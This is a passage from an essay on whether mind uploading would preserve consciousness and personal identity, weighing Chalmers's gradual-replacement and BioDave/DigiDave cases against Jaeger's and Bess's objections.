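Uploading raises the same worry for a single person. Chalmers thinks the first method may be to freeze a brain, slice it into layers, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the information into a computer model. This process destroys the brain. If experience needs living tissue, the result might talk and behave like the person but would have no experiences.

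It could be very hard to find out whether people with partly replaced brains are conscious. Chalmers predicts that few will seriously doubt it once they have friends and relatives with such brains who behave normally. But those friends and relatives would be just as convincing if they were not conscious.

Jaeger puts the chance that uploading will ever make anyone immortal at "basically zero". He says a copy of your consciousness in the cloud would be a simulation and would not be you. Calling it a simulation is the familiar holistic claim. Whether it would be you is a separate question, because an upload might fail to be you even if it was fully conscious.

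Chalmers imagines that someone named Dave has been uploaded by a method that leaves his brain unharmed. There are now two conscious beings: BioDave, who has Dave's body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. Most people would say BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's house and friends. If DigiDave is not Dave while the original brain exists, it is hard to see how destroying that brain could turn him into Dave. But if surgeons instead replaced 1% of Dave's brain with working silicon every month for 100 months, and he stayed conscious throughout, it would be just as hard to name the month in which Dave stopped existing.

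Chalmers finds both arguments strong. He leans towards thinking that a person would survive even a destructive upload, but he would hesitate before having one, and he considers gradual replacement the safest method. Philosophers are divided on the similar question of whether a person would survive a teletransporter that destroyed her body and built a duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 38% leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Among those who thought a person's identity depends on her body or brain, 12% chose survival and 70% chose death.

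Jaeger objects to gradual replacement by contrasting a brain with the ship of Theseus. The Athenians could replace the ship's planks one by one while it was in dock, but he says that shutting down a living body for repairs would kill it. In *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*, the historian Michael Bess objects to scanning. He says that a record of a brain's activity at one moment is no more a person than a millisecond of Beethoven's Fifth is the symphony.

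The same evidence bears on both objections. For some operations, surgeons stop a patient's circulation and cool her until her brain's electrical activity ceases, and she usually wakes up with her memories. So a short interruption need not be lethal, and much of what makes her who she is must lie in the lasting structure of her brain rather than in its activity at any moment. A scan of that structure would be more like the score than a millisecond of the performance. This doesn't prove that a scan would be enough, because the surgeons preserve her living tissue as well as its structure.

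Bess also argues, more holistically, that a machine could hold a recognisably human person only if it reproduced hormones, pain, hunger and lapses of memory, and lived among friends, rivals and family. People who dream of uploading usually want to escape at least some of this, but Bess concludes that doing so would leave the self behind. He may be right about a sudden, total change, but people remain themselves through blindness, paralysis and exile, so a person can survive losing some of what he lists.

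A healthy person loses little by waiting until more is known and could lose everything by being wrong, but someone who is about to die has much less to lose. As Chalmers points out, the question already matters to people who pay to have their brains frozen after death, because they can leave instructions about what to do with their brains. Anyone who thinks that experience needs living tissue should instruct future doctors to revive the brain and not to slice it up for a scan.
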